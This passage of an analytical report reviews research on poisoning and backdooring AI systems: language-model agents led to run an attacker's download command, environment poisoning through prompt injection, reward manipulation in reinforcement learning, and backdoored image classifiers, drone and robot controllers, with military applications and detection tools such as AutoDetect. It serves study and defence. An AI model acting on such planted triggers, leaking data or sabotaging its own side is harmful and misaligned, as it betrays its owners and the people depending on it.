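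The training rule may explain this. A share p of the data causes roughly a share p of the changes to the weights. Over a training set of N tokens, the total push towards the backdoor is therefore roughly proportional to p × N, which is the number of poisoned tokens. Adding clean data raises N and lowers p, so the total push stays about the same. Clean documents could still erode the backdoor between poisoned documents, but they interfere with it little because they never contain the trigger.

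The pretraining experiments used a simple payload that made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. In NIST's terms, that is closer to an availability breakdown. To turn a system against its own side, an attacker needs it to take a particular harmful action, and that behavior has to persist through all the later training that prepares the model for use.

### From a web page to a command on the owner's computer

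Hu and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, tested for this in October 2026. They built command-line agents, which turn a user's request into a command for the computer to run. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time without changing the command, so the same planted command could be used to steal files one month and delete them the next.

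The attacker in this experiment can only add documents to the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of it. Hu and colleagues trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, using the design of the open Qwen3 models at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then gave each model three rounds of clean post-training: first on example conversations and commands, then on pairs of better and worse answers chosen for safety, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded correct commands.

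The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. A "demonstration" is a sample dialogue in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the harmful command. A "declaration" presents the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose, for instance in a forum answer or a note about a software change. The researchers also compared two triggers. The rare trigger is an odd string of characters that ordinary text never contains, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The ordinary trigger is any file path containing the name of a certain AI company. Machines at that company would produce such paths on their own, so the attacker would never need access to them.

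The table gives the results for declarations at a 0.1% poison rate, after all post-training. Hu and colleagues tried each of about 1,000 requests 32 times. The middle column gives the share of requests on which the agent wrote the harmful command at least once, and the last column gives the share of all attempts on which it did so. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

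| Trigger and model size | At least once in 32 attempts | Per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary, 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary, 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare, 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare, 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare, 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

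Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-attempt figure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for an office assistant with thousands of users, but the per-attempt figure is more relevant to an enemy who needs a particular machine to fail at a particular hour. For the rare trigger, that figure is under 2%.

The backdoor also works unevenly across requests, as the two columns together show. If every request carried the same 1.8% chance per attempt, 32 attempts would produce at least one success on about 44% of requests (1 − 0.982³² ≈ 0.44), but the measured figure was 10.5%. So the rare trigger did nothing on most requests, and on the few where it worked at all, it worked on about 17% of attempts.

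Success rose with model size for both triggers. All three models were trained on the same data with the same amount of poison, so the difference comes from size alone. But training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions gave very different results. With the ordinary trigger, the best run of the 0.6-billion-parameter model succeeded more often than the worst run of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Only the 4-billion-parameter model did clearly better than the others, and only with the ordinary trigger.

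Demonstrations hardly worked. With the 4-billion model they reached 3.2% for the ordinary trigger and 0.0% for the rare one, in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a sample dialogue teaches the model a way of responding, which later training on clean dialogues can overwrite, while a stated fact becomes something the model treats as true and can act on in a new setting. They didn't test that explanation directly. The result is bad for defenders because a filter can find planted chat transcripts in web text fairly easily, but can't easily distinguish a false sentence in a technical note from the sentences around it.

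The 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after the first round of post-training. Pretraining had taught it the link but not the format in which agents give commands. Preference training and reinforcement learning then left the rate almost unchanged, at 91.3% and 92.7%. A buyer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore badly underestimate the danger. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors can survive safety training, but they planted theirs by fine-tuning a finished model.

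### What the controls rule out

Two checks link the behaviour to the poison and its trigger. Hu and colleagues trained models the same way without the poison, and these never wrote the harmful command, with or without a trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models also never wrote it on a standard set of 300 shell tasks without a trigger. On trigger-free versions of the rare-trigger requests, they wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts.

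Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the models poisoned with declarations produced the correct first word of a shell command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from differences between the two sets of requests other than the trigger. The ordinary-trigger requests ask the agent to set something up, and one example even mentions a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a natural response. For the rare trigger, Hu and colleagues removed any request to download or install something, since it might act as a trigger on its own. The agent then had to drop an unrelated task, such as checking the dates on some files, to run the attacker's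 command.

The reported controls also don't include setup requests without the company's name, so they don't rule out that the poisoned model runs the attacker's script in response to many setup requests, whoever owns the machine. That would make the backdoor less precise than intended and easier to find, and it would put more people at risk.

The experiment counted an attempt as a success if the agent wrote the command, and nobody ran it on a victim's machine. This limitation makes little practical difference, since an AI judge rated 98.5% of the ordinary-trigger commands and 93.7% of the rare-trigger ones as working commands. A more important limitation is that Hu and colleagues inserted their documents directly into FineWeb, a web collection that its makers had already filtered. The experiment therefore tested the effect of poison already in the training data, but did not test how much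 of it would have got past the filter.

### Is it the count or the share that matters?

Souly's 250 documents and Hu's 0.1% are easier to compare in tokens. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly's 250 documents. At about 200 tokens per document, that is half a million documents.

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, down to 0.0005%, or one token in 200,000. The smallest dose was 500,000 tokens in 2,500 short documents, close to Souly's 420,000 tokens in 250 longer ones. After post-training, the agent wrote the harmful command at least once in repeated attempts at 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of all attempts. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger.

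A similar dose therefore had some effect in both experiments, but that doesn't mean Hu's result confirms Souly's. A model can produce gibberish in countless ways, but to write the harmful command it must reproduce an exact web address and a working instruction, in a chat format that was absent from the poisoned data. The studies also measured different things. Souly's attack worked reliably at this dose, while Hu's worked on about 14 requests in 1,000, given 32 attempts at each. Hu's result comes from a single training run, and results at the full dose had varied from 3.8% to 20.0% between runs.

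The result at the middle dose shows that weakness. With 50,000 documents, twenty times as many, the rate was 0.8%, lower than the 1.4% with 2,500. A second set of requests gave the same order, 0.4% with 50,000 documents and 1.7% with 2,500, so the difference comes from the trained models and not from the choice of requests. Hu and colleagues attribute it to chance in single runs, which seems right. The 1.4% is therefore better read as a sign that the rate is slightly above zero than as a measurement of it.

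A few runs on other training sets allow a rough test of whether a fixed number of documents has a fixed effect. Each model read a training set suited to its size, with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger:

| Model size | Training set | Poison rate | At least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
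| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

These numbers fit neither theory. If only the count mattered, the three results should be about equal, or rise with model size. The smallest model should have been affected most if only the share mattered. The middle figure is also higher than any of the three runs in which a model of that size received ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger training set. The table has only one run per row, which is too few to decide between the theories.

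Every model that received only 250 of Hu's documents scored zero. This is consistent with the results of Souly and colleagues, because Hu's task was harder and 250 documents of 200 tokens contain only 50,000 tokens, about an eighth of the amount Souly and colleagues used. Given Hu's result, 250 documents is not a reliable estimate of how many an attacker needs to take over an agent.

Whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data matters most for the largest models. If an attacker needed 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token training set, that would be 15 billion tokens, or 75 million documents of the length Hu used, which would be hard to hide. If half a million documents were enough regardless of the training set's size, a state with a few servers could manage it. If hundreds were enough, one person could. Souly's experiments support a number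 in the hundreds for attacks that make a model produce gibberish. For attacks that make a model take a harmful action, no experiment has yet tested whether the number or the share matters. That would take repeated runs with the same number of poisoned documents in training sets of very different sizes.

### Poisoning the later training

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. A developer may fine-tune an agent on a few thousand records, so an attacker who can add records at this stage needs to write very little. Gaining that access is difficult because companies usually choose these records themselves.

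*BadAgent* (2024), an early demonstration by Yifei Wang and colleagues, planted backdoors in agents by fine-tuning them on data in which half the examples were poisoned. An attacker who trains a model and then gives it away could poison that much, because they control all of the data. The experiment is little evidence of whether an attacker could plant a backdoor by slipping a few records into another company's data.

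Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, came closer to that case. They worked with open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and two standard tests, one in which an agent uses a shop's or an airline's software tools and one in which it works through websites. The harmful action was to send a user's private information to the attacker's server. They studied three routes:

- The attacker supplies some of the records used for fine-tuning.
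- The attacker publishes a base model that already contains the backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean records.
- The attacker tampers with a web page or tool that a developer's agent visits while collecting records.

Boisvert and colleagues call the third route environment poisoning. A strong "teacher" agent collects the records, and the developer then trains a cheaper "student" on them. The attacker hides a trigger in a page, along with a prompt injection that tells the agent to leak data. The teacher obeys, so the record shows the trigger followed by a leak. Training on that record gives the student a lasting tendency to leak data after seeing the trigger.

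The tampered pages and tools produced 200 poisoned records out of 4,000 (5%) in the shop test and 1,242 out of 54,000 (2.3%) in the website test. All three routes worked, and a small number of poisoned records was enough to make an agent leak data with more than 80% success while still doing its normal tasks well. Four guardrail models, which screen data or actions for signs of trouble, failed to stop the attack, as did a tool that inspects a model's weights.

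The 200 records are not directly comparable to Souly's 250 documents, because they made up 5% of everything the student learned from, while Souly's documents made up at most 0.007% of the training data. The test of the poisoned base model also favored the attacker, since it started from models whose training data had been 50% or 25% poisoned. Those shares are realistic for an attacker who publishes the model. In *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, its own account of the research, the business-software company ServiceNow notes that buyers can inspect code but often treat datasets and pretrained weights as black boxes.

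Clean training may strengthen a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes a model whose poisoned fine-tuning data taught it to forward the user's question to the attacker's server and use the reply in its answer. If the replies are good, the model gets more answers right. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, so the developer's own training reinforces sending users' questions to the attacker.

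This may explain why reinforcement learning left Hu's backdoor alone or weakened it slightly. Downloading the attacker's script didn't help the agent complete its task, so it earned no reward. An attacker who wants reinforcement learning to strengthen a backdoor has to make it useful for the task. The trigger must also come up often enough during training for the backdoored behavior to be rewarded, and each time it does, the developer has a chance to notice. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* uses phrases like those in standing task instructions as triggers, because they are common enough and specific enough.

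Coding agents have become a particular concern because they routinely run commands on their owners' machines. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study published on 12 November, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (2026), from the same month, attacks models of 4 and 9 billion parameters that learn from a much larger model's work. It started with about 2,400 correctly solved tasks as clean data, and each fine-tuning run fitted on a single graphics processor, so an attacker would need neither a large dataset nor a data centre. It evaluates the models in three harnesses, which is useful because an owner can swap the harness and keep the same model.

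Some agents now improve themselves by rewriting their own software and keeping the versions that score best on a benchmark, which serves as their training data. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) shows with three such systems that an attacker could poison this benchmark. In one poisoned benchmark, every test server presents an untrusted security certificate, so the agent can pass only by writing code that skips the certificate check, even though the scoring never explicitly rewards insecure code. The attack succeeds if the evolved agent goes on to write insecure code for an unrelated, harmless task, which would lead its owner to install weaknesses in their own systems.

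### From small models to frontier and military ones

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest one trained to take actions had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success rate was still rising at the largest size they tested. That is a reasonable guess from three sizes, but other things change with scale too. Developers now often add a phase of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how that affects a backdoor. Hu's best agents also reproduced the exact reference command on only about 12% of ordinary shell tasks. Models that weak have little judgement that could override a backdoor. The experiments can't show whether a frontier agent would recognise a strange download as an attack or just remember the poisoned data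 better.

The small size of the models in these experiments is realistic for some military uses. A drone or a field computer may have no room for a frontier model, so armies may well use models of a few billion parameters that someone else trained. Hu's results give such an army good reason not to rely on clean fine-tuning to remove the effects of earlier poisoning. The army's fine-tuning data may be harder to reach than the open web, but if the dataset has only a few thousand records, a careless contractor or a captured device could supply a meaningful share of them.

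The larger gap between these experiments and an attack on the patrol drone is in the payloads. Every success in Hu's experiment was one memorised command. Hu and colleagues say they haven't shown that an attacker can plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, or a trigger that depends on a combination of circumstances. To send a missile at a friendly convoy, the drone's planner would need both, because it would have to work out where the convoy was and write a believable plan around it. None of these results shows that poisoned web text could teach a model to do that.

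For software agents at a headquarters, by contrast, the memorised command may be enough, because the attacker's script can supply whatever capability the model lacks. The script needs a connection to the attacker's server, which a closed military network wouldn't provide. Boisvert and colleagues point out that a backdoor could then use actions that stay inside the network, such as deleting data or changing who has permission to see it. The ordinary trigger would suit such an attack well, because every army has folder names, unit titles and equipment codes that appear almost only on its own computers, and any of them could serve as one.

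## Experiments on target recognition, robots and drone control

The patrol drone's classifier is a simpler target than its planner, because the attacker only has to make it swap one label for another. Researchers showed in 2017 that poisoned photographs can train an image classifier to make such a swap. Others have since planted backdoors in controllers that learn from rewards and in models that steer robot arms. Most of these experiments used civilian photographs, video games or laboratory robots.

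### How a backdoor enters an image classifier

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier, or who downloads one and adapts it. The customer checks the network's accuracy on private images and also chooses its design, so the attacker can't add a second network to detect the trigger and has to build the detector into the customer's design. Gu and colleagues did this by copying some of the training images, adding the trigger to the copies, giving them the label they wanted, and training the network on both the originals and the copies.

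The first experiment used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. A network poisoned to read one digit as another did so on more than 99.9% of the images with the pixel, and its error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Some filters in its first layer, small grids of weights that respond to particular shapes, had come to respond to the trigger.

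Gu and colleagues ran an experiment closer to target recognition, using 8,612 images of US road signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). The trigger was a digitally added picture about the size of a sticky note. The poisoned detectors misclassified 90% to 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned detector. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed a problem.

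Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This was a single photograph, and the 95% is the detector's confidence in that classification, so it doesn't measure how often the attack works outdoors.

The attacker in that study ran the whole training process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who can only slip images into the training set and knows nothing about the model or the other data. The target was a face-recognition system with about 600,000 training images. Adding 57 pictures of people with glasses drawn on (about 0.01% of the training set), all labelled as one chosen person, made the system identify about 90% of faces with those glasses as that person.

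Chen and colleagues also tried drawing the glasses faintly in the training pictures, so that a human checker would be unlikely to notice them. The choice of trigger made a large difference. Using 57 pictures still gave over 90% success with purple sunglasses but about 7% with black-framed glasses, which needed roughly ten times as many pictures to reach a similar success rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

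The researchers then asked five friends to wear real glasses and photographed each of them from five angles. This attack worked only when the poisoned data included both digitally edited images and real photographs of other people in the same glasses. With sunglasses, the system mistook two friends for the chosen person in every photograph after 40 poisoned images. After 200, the attack still failed on some photographs of the other three. With reading glasses, the attack succeeded on at least one of the five photographs of each friend after 80 poisoned images.

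### Three errors with different uses in war

A drone's camera image usually contains several objects, so the software has to find each one before identifying it. An attacker can corrupt either step, and the resulting errors harm the drone's own side in different ways.

| Error | Where the trigger could go | Harm to the drone's own side |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle vanishes | On an enemy vehicle, or on a friendly one near a target | The enemy passes unseen, or the drone fires without registering the friendly vehicle |
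| A friendly vehicle becomes "hostile" | On the friendly vehicle, or elsewhere in the picture | The drone may attack it |
| An enemy vehicle becomes "friendly" | On the enemy vehicle | The enemy gets past the drone and may come close enough to attack |

The method that made a model classify stop signs as speed limit signs could in principle make one classify friendly trucks as hostile, because labels are arbitrary names in training. The success rate might be quite different, because both armies may drive the same model of truck with different markings.

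BadDet, a set of attacks that Chan and colleagues published in 2022, suggests that the attacker might not need to get a mark onto a friendly truck. In one version, a patch anywhere in the picture changes the labels of the objects in it. An enemy could put the patch on a wall beside the supply road, and friendly trucks might register as hostile as they drove past.

### A test on military vehicles

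In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried this version of BadDet on pictures of military vehicles. Because large public datasets of military vehicles are scarce, they built a small one, MilCivVeh, from online images. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank.

They fine-tuned two widely used object detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, on poisoned copies of the dataset. The patch was meant to make the detectors label other objects as military trucks. The dataset doesn't distinguish friendly vehicles from hostile ones, so the closest equivalent to an attack on friendly forces is misidentifying a civilian car as a military truck.

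The table gives the range of results across nine patch sizes. The last column is the F1 score on clean images, which is 100 for a perfect detector and falls when a detector misses or mislabels objects.

| Poison rate | Detector | Attack success rate | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | YOLOv3 | – | 94.2 |
| 0% | YOLOv10 | – | 94.9 |
| 20% | YOLOv10 | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2 |
| 30% | YOLOv3 | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0 |
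| 30% | YOLOv10 | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1 |
| 40% | YOLOv3 | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1 |
| 40% | YOLOv10 | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7 |

The attack required poisoning a very large share of the data, and by the time it succeeded about half the time, the detector performed noticeably poorly. Even these success rates overstate the attack's effectiveness. Liezenga and colleagues found that the detectors often mislabelled clean images as military trucks at least as frequently as images with the patch. The detectors seem to have learned from the false labels that many things are military trucks, rather than that the patch indicates one. Ordinary testing would expose this general fault, and it is only weak evidence of a backdoor.

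The poisoned shares are large, but MilCivVeh is so small that 20% of it is fewer than 300 images, which one person could produce. Chen and colleagues needed only 57 images in a far larger dataset, so a shortage of poisoned images probably doesn't explain why this attack did so badly. Object detection is harder to poison than classification, and the detectors were fine-tuned only briefly on a small dataset. The experiment can't separate the effects of these factors. The original BadDet attack did better on everyday photographs, with success rates of 48.5% and 75.7% on two standard datasets at a 30% poison rate.

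Liezenga and colleagues also looked for a tool that could find the poisoned images before training. They scored each tool by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. They tried four tools from factory inspection, where cameras look for defects in near-identical products. Three did no better than guessing on a large set of everyday photographs, so the researchers dropped them. The fourth, PaDiM, scored 0.538 on MilCivVeh. PAD, a tool designed to find adversarial patches, did well on MilCivVeh (0.902) but poorly on the everyday photographs (0.633).

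The researchers' own tool, AutoDetect, scored 0.941 on MilCivVeh and 0.965 on the everyday photographs. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds unfamiliar patches badly. AutoDetect divides the image into overlapping squares, finds the square with the largest average error, and flags the image if that error is unusually large compared with the errors in a clean sample. For MilCivVeh, a clean sample of 99 images was enough, and a person could check that many by hand.

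AutoDetect works best when its squares are the same size as the patch. At its standard setting of 25 pixels, it scored 0.527 for 15-pixel patches and 0.503 for 10-pixel patches on the everyday photographs, little better than guessing. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches could affect a model much. Their own attack results give little support for that, since the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate (39.4%) at a 30% poison rate. The false labels may explain much of that figure too, but an army shouldn't assume that small patches are harmless.

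Half the images in these tests were poisoned, but a real dataset might contain very few. Suppose an army has a million images, of which 250 are poisoned, and its tool wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Its staff would have to look through about 50,000 false alarms to find the poisoned images. AutoDetect searches for visible patches, and its designers don't expect it to catch attacks that make subtler changes to images.

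### Controllers that learn from rewards

Controllers can also learn by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, instead of from labelled examples. A drone's steering program might fly thousands of simulated patrols, gaining points for staying on course and losing them for crashing. An attacker can poison this training by altering what the program observes or the points it receives.

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this on programs that play six Atari video games. They put a nine-pixel patch in the corner of 20,000 of the 80 million training frames, a poison rate of 0.025%. On those frames, the program received a reward of +1 if it took the action the attacker wanted and −1 if it took any other.

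The penalty matters as much as the bonus. The training method compares the score it expects after an action a in situation s, written Q(s, a), with the average over all actions, V(s). It then makes actions with a large advantage more likely:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

If every action on a marked frame earned a bonus, V would rise along with Q, and no action would have an advantage. Penalising the other actions keeps V down, so the attacker's chosen action has an advantage.

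The poisoned programs took the attacker's chosen action on 99% to 100% of frames with the patch and otherwise played about as well as normal ones. In the game Breakout, a poisoned program lost a life after about 25 patched frames in a row, compared with 723 for a normal program. The attack also worked when the attacker could alter only the frames and points during training, not the program's actions. A company that supplies the simulator would have that access.

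Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, proved that fixed bonuses and penalties can fail. Suppose the attacker wants the drone to turn towards its own base. The turn earns a bonus, but it also costs the drone all the points it would have earned by finishing the patrol, and if those are worth more, training will teach it to ignore the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues solved this by letting the attacker wait until the end of each simulated run, see what points came later, and adjust the reward to cancel them. When the trigger is present, the reward becomes

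1 − γV(s′) for the attacker's action, and −γV(s′) for any other.

V(s′) is the score the program expects from the next situation onwards, and γ is a discount that makes later points count for less. The program judges an action by its reward plus γV(s′), so the later points cancel out and leave 1 or 0. A matching correction one step earlier keeps the trigger from affecting behaviour at other times. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best strategy under these altered rewards always takes the attacker's action when the trigger appears and is otherwise the best strategy for the original task.

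In practice the attacker has to estimate V(s′), but the method still reached 100% success in all six simulations, which included merging onto a motorway, steering a robot car and trading Bitcoin. The poisoned programs earned at least 96.5% of a clean program's score. On the motorway task, a version of the TrojDRL attack that, like this method, does not alter the program's actions reached only 57% success. In the trading simulation, as few as 0.0006% of observations were poisoned. However, the attacker must have broken into the computer that runs the training, and the altered rewards can become large enough for a defender to spot.

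These two studies tested programs that act alone, with no teammates to attack. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied teams of three to eight simulated soldiers in the strategy game StarCraft. The researchers retrained one member of each team to carry a backdoor and left the others clean. The trigger was a short series of movements by a nearby enemy unit. This suits an attacker because an enemy on a battlefield controls its own movements and needs no access to the drone or to friendly territory to set it off.

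To teach the backdoored unit what to do next, Fang and colleagues recorded the situations in which the team had done worst, then rewarded the unit for pushing its teammates towards those situations and for changing what they would otherwise have done. The poisoned teams won 91% to 96% of their games without the trigger, slightly fewer than clean teams, and 0% to 18% with it.

In the games that Fang and colleagues describe, the backdoored unit left the battle but stayed in sight of its teammates. Some of them moved into bad positions, the team stopped concentrating its fire, and the enemy killed them all. Fang and colleagues don't describe the unit firing on its teammates, but its behaviour got them killed. An army might find this harder to recognise as sabotage than a direct attack, because each drone would appear to have been shot down by the enemy. The attacker in this study could retrain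 the unit's model, and used the trigger in 2% to 5% of training games.

Some agents also learn from one another while in use. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) describes an attack that splits a backdoor among several agents. A clean agent that learns from all of them ends up with the complete backdoor. If drones learned from one another this way, an army that inspected only the suspicious ones could miss the drone with the complete backdoor.

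### Robots that turn pictures and words into movement

Newer robots use vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and produce movements directly. For a typical robot arm, each output is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. A drone that worked this way would have no separate classifier or planner for an inspector to check.

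*BadVLA* (2025) planted a backdoor in such models in two stages. The attacker first trained the part that processes pictures so that a trigger, such as a red mug, strongly changed its output, while its output for clean pictures stayed the same. The attacker then froze that part and trained the rest of the model on clean data only. The model never learned how to respond to the trigger, so when the trigger appeared, its movements drifted until the task failed.

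In simulated household tasks, the attack's average success rate was between 96% and 98%, depending on the trigger. The study counts any failed task as a success for the attacker, which is a low bar. A robot arm that drops a cup is useless to its owner, but an attacker who wants a drone to hit a friendly convoy fails if the drone simply crashes. The attacker also controlled the training process. Ordinary data poisoning, with random actions as labels, ruined the models completely, even when the trigger was absent.

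Later studies made physical robot arms carry out actions that the attacker had chosen. *AttackVLA* (2025) trained an arm to put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin, or on a plate, when the trigger was present. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), the arm had four tasks with bowls, cups and toy apples, and the trigger was an extra blue cup on the table. For each task, the researchers added two poisoned demonstrations to 200 clean ones. The attack counted as successful if the arm put the blue cup on a plate and left the objects in its instructions alone.

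| Study | Setting | The attacker's aim | Attack success rate | Success at ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | Simulation | Make the task fail | 96–98% | 93–100% |
| *AttackVLA* | Physical arm | Make the arm carry out a chosen action | 50% | 60% |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | Physical arm | Make the arm move a different object | 57.5% | 60% |

The physical arms were unreliable even without an attack, and their weaknesses in seeing and gripping probably limited the attacks too. Failure at the instructed task is therefore a poor measure of these attacks. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, the arm failed its instructed task in 72 of 80 trials with the trigger, but also in 32 of 80 without it. The 46 triggered trials in which it did what the attacker wanted are better evidence, because an arm is unlikely to put the wrong cup on the plate that often by accident. In the other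 26 failures, it did neither task. With only 80 trials, the attack's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%.

Two poisoned demonstrations per task is very few, and developers have a strong incentive to use other people's demonstrations because recording their own is costly. But the developer here used only about 200 per task, and two would be a much smaller share of a larger collection.

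Other researchers have worked on making the trigger harder to notice. *FlowHijack* (2026) used ordinary features of a scene as triggers, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer. *State Backdoor* (2026) used the robot's own starting position, so a person watching would see nothing added to the scene. The equivalent for a drone might be a certain height or heading at the start of an attack run.

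*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) went further, with a backdoor that required three cues at once: the robot's position, something in the picture and a word in the instruction. The backdoor never fired with only one or two of them, so a tester who found two cues and tried them together would still see normal behaviour. Hu and colleagues had not shown that a trigger could depend on a combination of circumstances in their language-model agents, but the trigger in this robot model does. However, it required much more poisoned data. On a sorting task, the backdoor succeeded 43% of the time at a 10% poison rate and 70% at a 30% rate.

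Attackers may also be able to choose exactly how the robot fails. In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained robots to miss in a specified way, for example by closing the gripper a set distance to one side of the object, and tested this in simulation and on real robots. If the same method worked on a weapon's aim, an error of fixed size and direction would be more useful to an enemy than a random one, and the weapon's owner might mistake it for bad calibration.

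An attacker may not need poisoning at all if a robot obeys commands written on signs, which is a form of prompt injection.

### From the laboratory to the battlefield

None of these robot experiments used a weapon or a flying drone, and their cameras were close to the objects. Distance alone could stop many visual triggers from working. If a drone's camera covers 40 degrees, its picture is about 73 metres wide at a range of 100 metres. Liezenga and colleagues used images 320 pixels across and tested patches as small as 10 pixels. In an image of that size from this camera, a patch one metre wide shrinks to 10 pixels at a range of only 44 metres. With images 1,920 pixels across, it shrinks to 10 pixels at about 260 metres. The attacker could use a larger trigger, such as the colour of a truck's whole roof, but more people would notice it.

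Changes in light are harder to assess from these studies. Liezenga and colleagues made their patches slightly transparent, partly to imitate lighting and partial cover, but they added all of them digitally. The backdoor in *BadVLA* still worked under heavy image compression and added noise, with average success of at least 94%. This suggests it could work through a cheap camera or a poor video link, but these tests didn't reproduce dusk, dust or glare. The experiments by Chen and colleagues are more informative because they used real glasses, and their results varied a great deal with the person and the angle.

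Using several sensors would help a defender in some designs. A painted mark may not show up on radar or a thermal camera, so if the drone fires only when separately trained classifiers agree, the attacker has to poison more than one. If a single network processes the data from all the sensors, it could learn to react to a mark that only one of them records. The models in *BadVLA* process both pictures and instructions, and a trigger in the picture was enough to set off the attack. More sensors also make testing harder. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) points out that each added sensor increases the work needed to design tests for self-driving cars and to prove that the results hold on real roads.

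An army can keep its own photographs secret, which protects them from strangers who post poisoned images on the web. But Liezenga and colleagues note that military developers increasingly use open datasets and pretrained models, because building a system without them is very slow and sometimes impossible. Secrecy also doesn't stop insiders. Chen and colleagues considered a single disloyal member of a data-collection team, who could easily add 57 pictures.

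Starting from a trustworthy pretrained model gives only partial protection. When Chen and colleagues attacked a system whose early layers came from clean training, the purple sunglasses attack needed 230 pictures instead of 57 to reach about the same success rate. With a pattern of random pixels blended into the whole image, 11 pictures were enough.

Retraining a poisoned pretrained model on clean data may weaken the backdoor without removing it. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a poisoned US road-sign detector on clean Swedish signs. The retrained detector correctly identified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. The trigger still caused errors, although the five new labels had no direct equivalent of the original swap from "stop" to "speed limit". When Gu and colleagues strengthened the connections that responded to the trigger before handing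 over the model for retraining, accuracy on signs with the trigger fell to 45.1%, and accuracy on clean signs also fell.

The backdoor in *BadVLA* also survived retraining on new tasks, with an average success rate still above 90%, but it was designed only to make the robot fail. An enemy who wants a friendly truck to register as "hostile" needs that specific error to survive retraining, and neither experiment tested that. Gu and colleagues did not retrain the early layers of the network, as was common practice, so an army that retrained every layer on its own photographs would have a better chance of erasing the backdoor.

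## Experiments on finding and removing planted behaviour

An army can look for planted behaviour in the training data, in the finished model's weights, in tests before the model enters service, and in what the model does afterwards. Each of these needs different access. A developer who trains a model can inspect everything. A buyer who downloads one has the weights but not the data, and a customer of an online service sees only the answers.

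### Filtering the training data

The simplest poisoned records contain both the trigger and the bad behaviour, so a filter can search for either. AutoDetect, for example, searches photographs for patches. Other tools are used after a model has trained on the data. They compare how the model processes each record internally, because records that share a trigger often cluster together.

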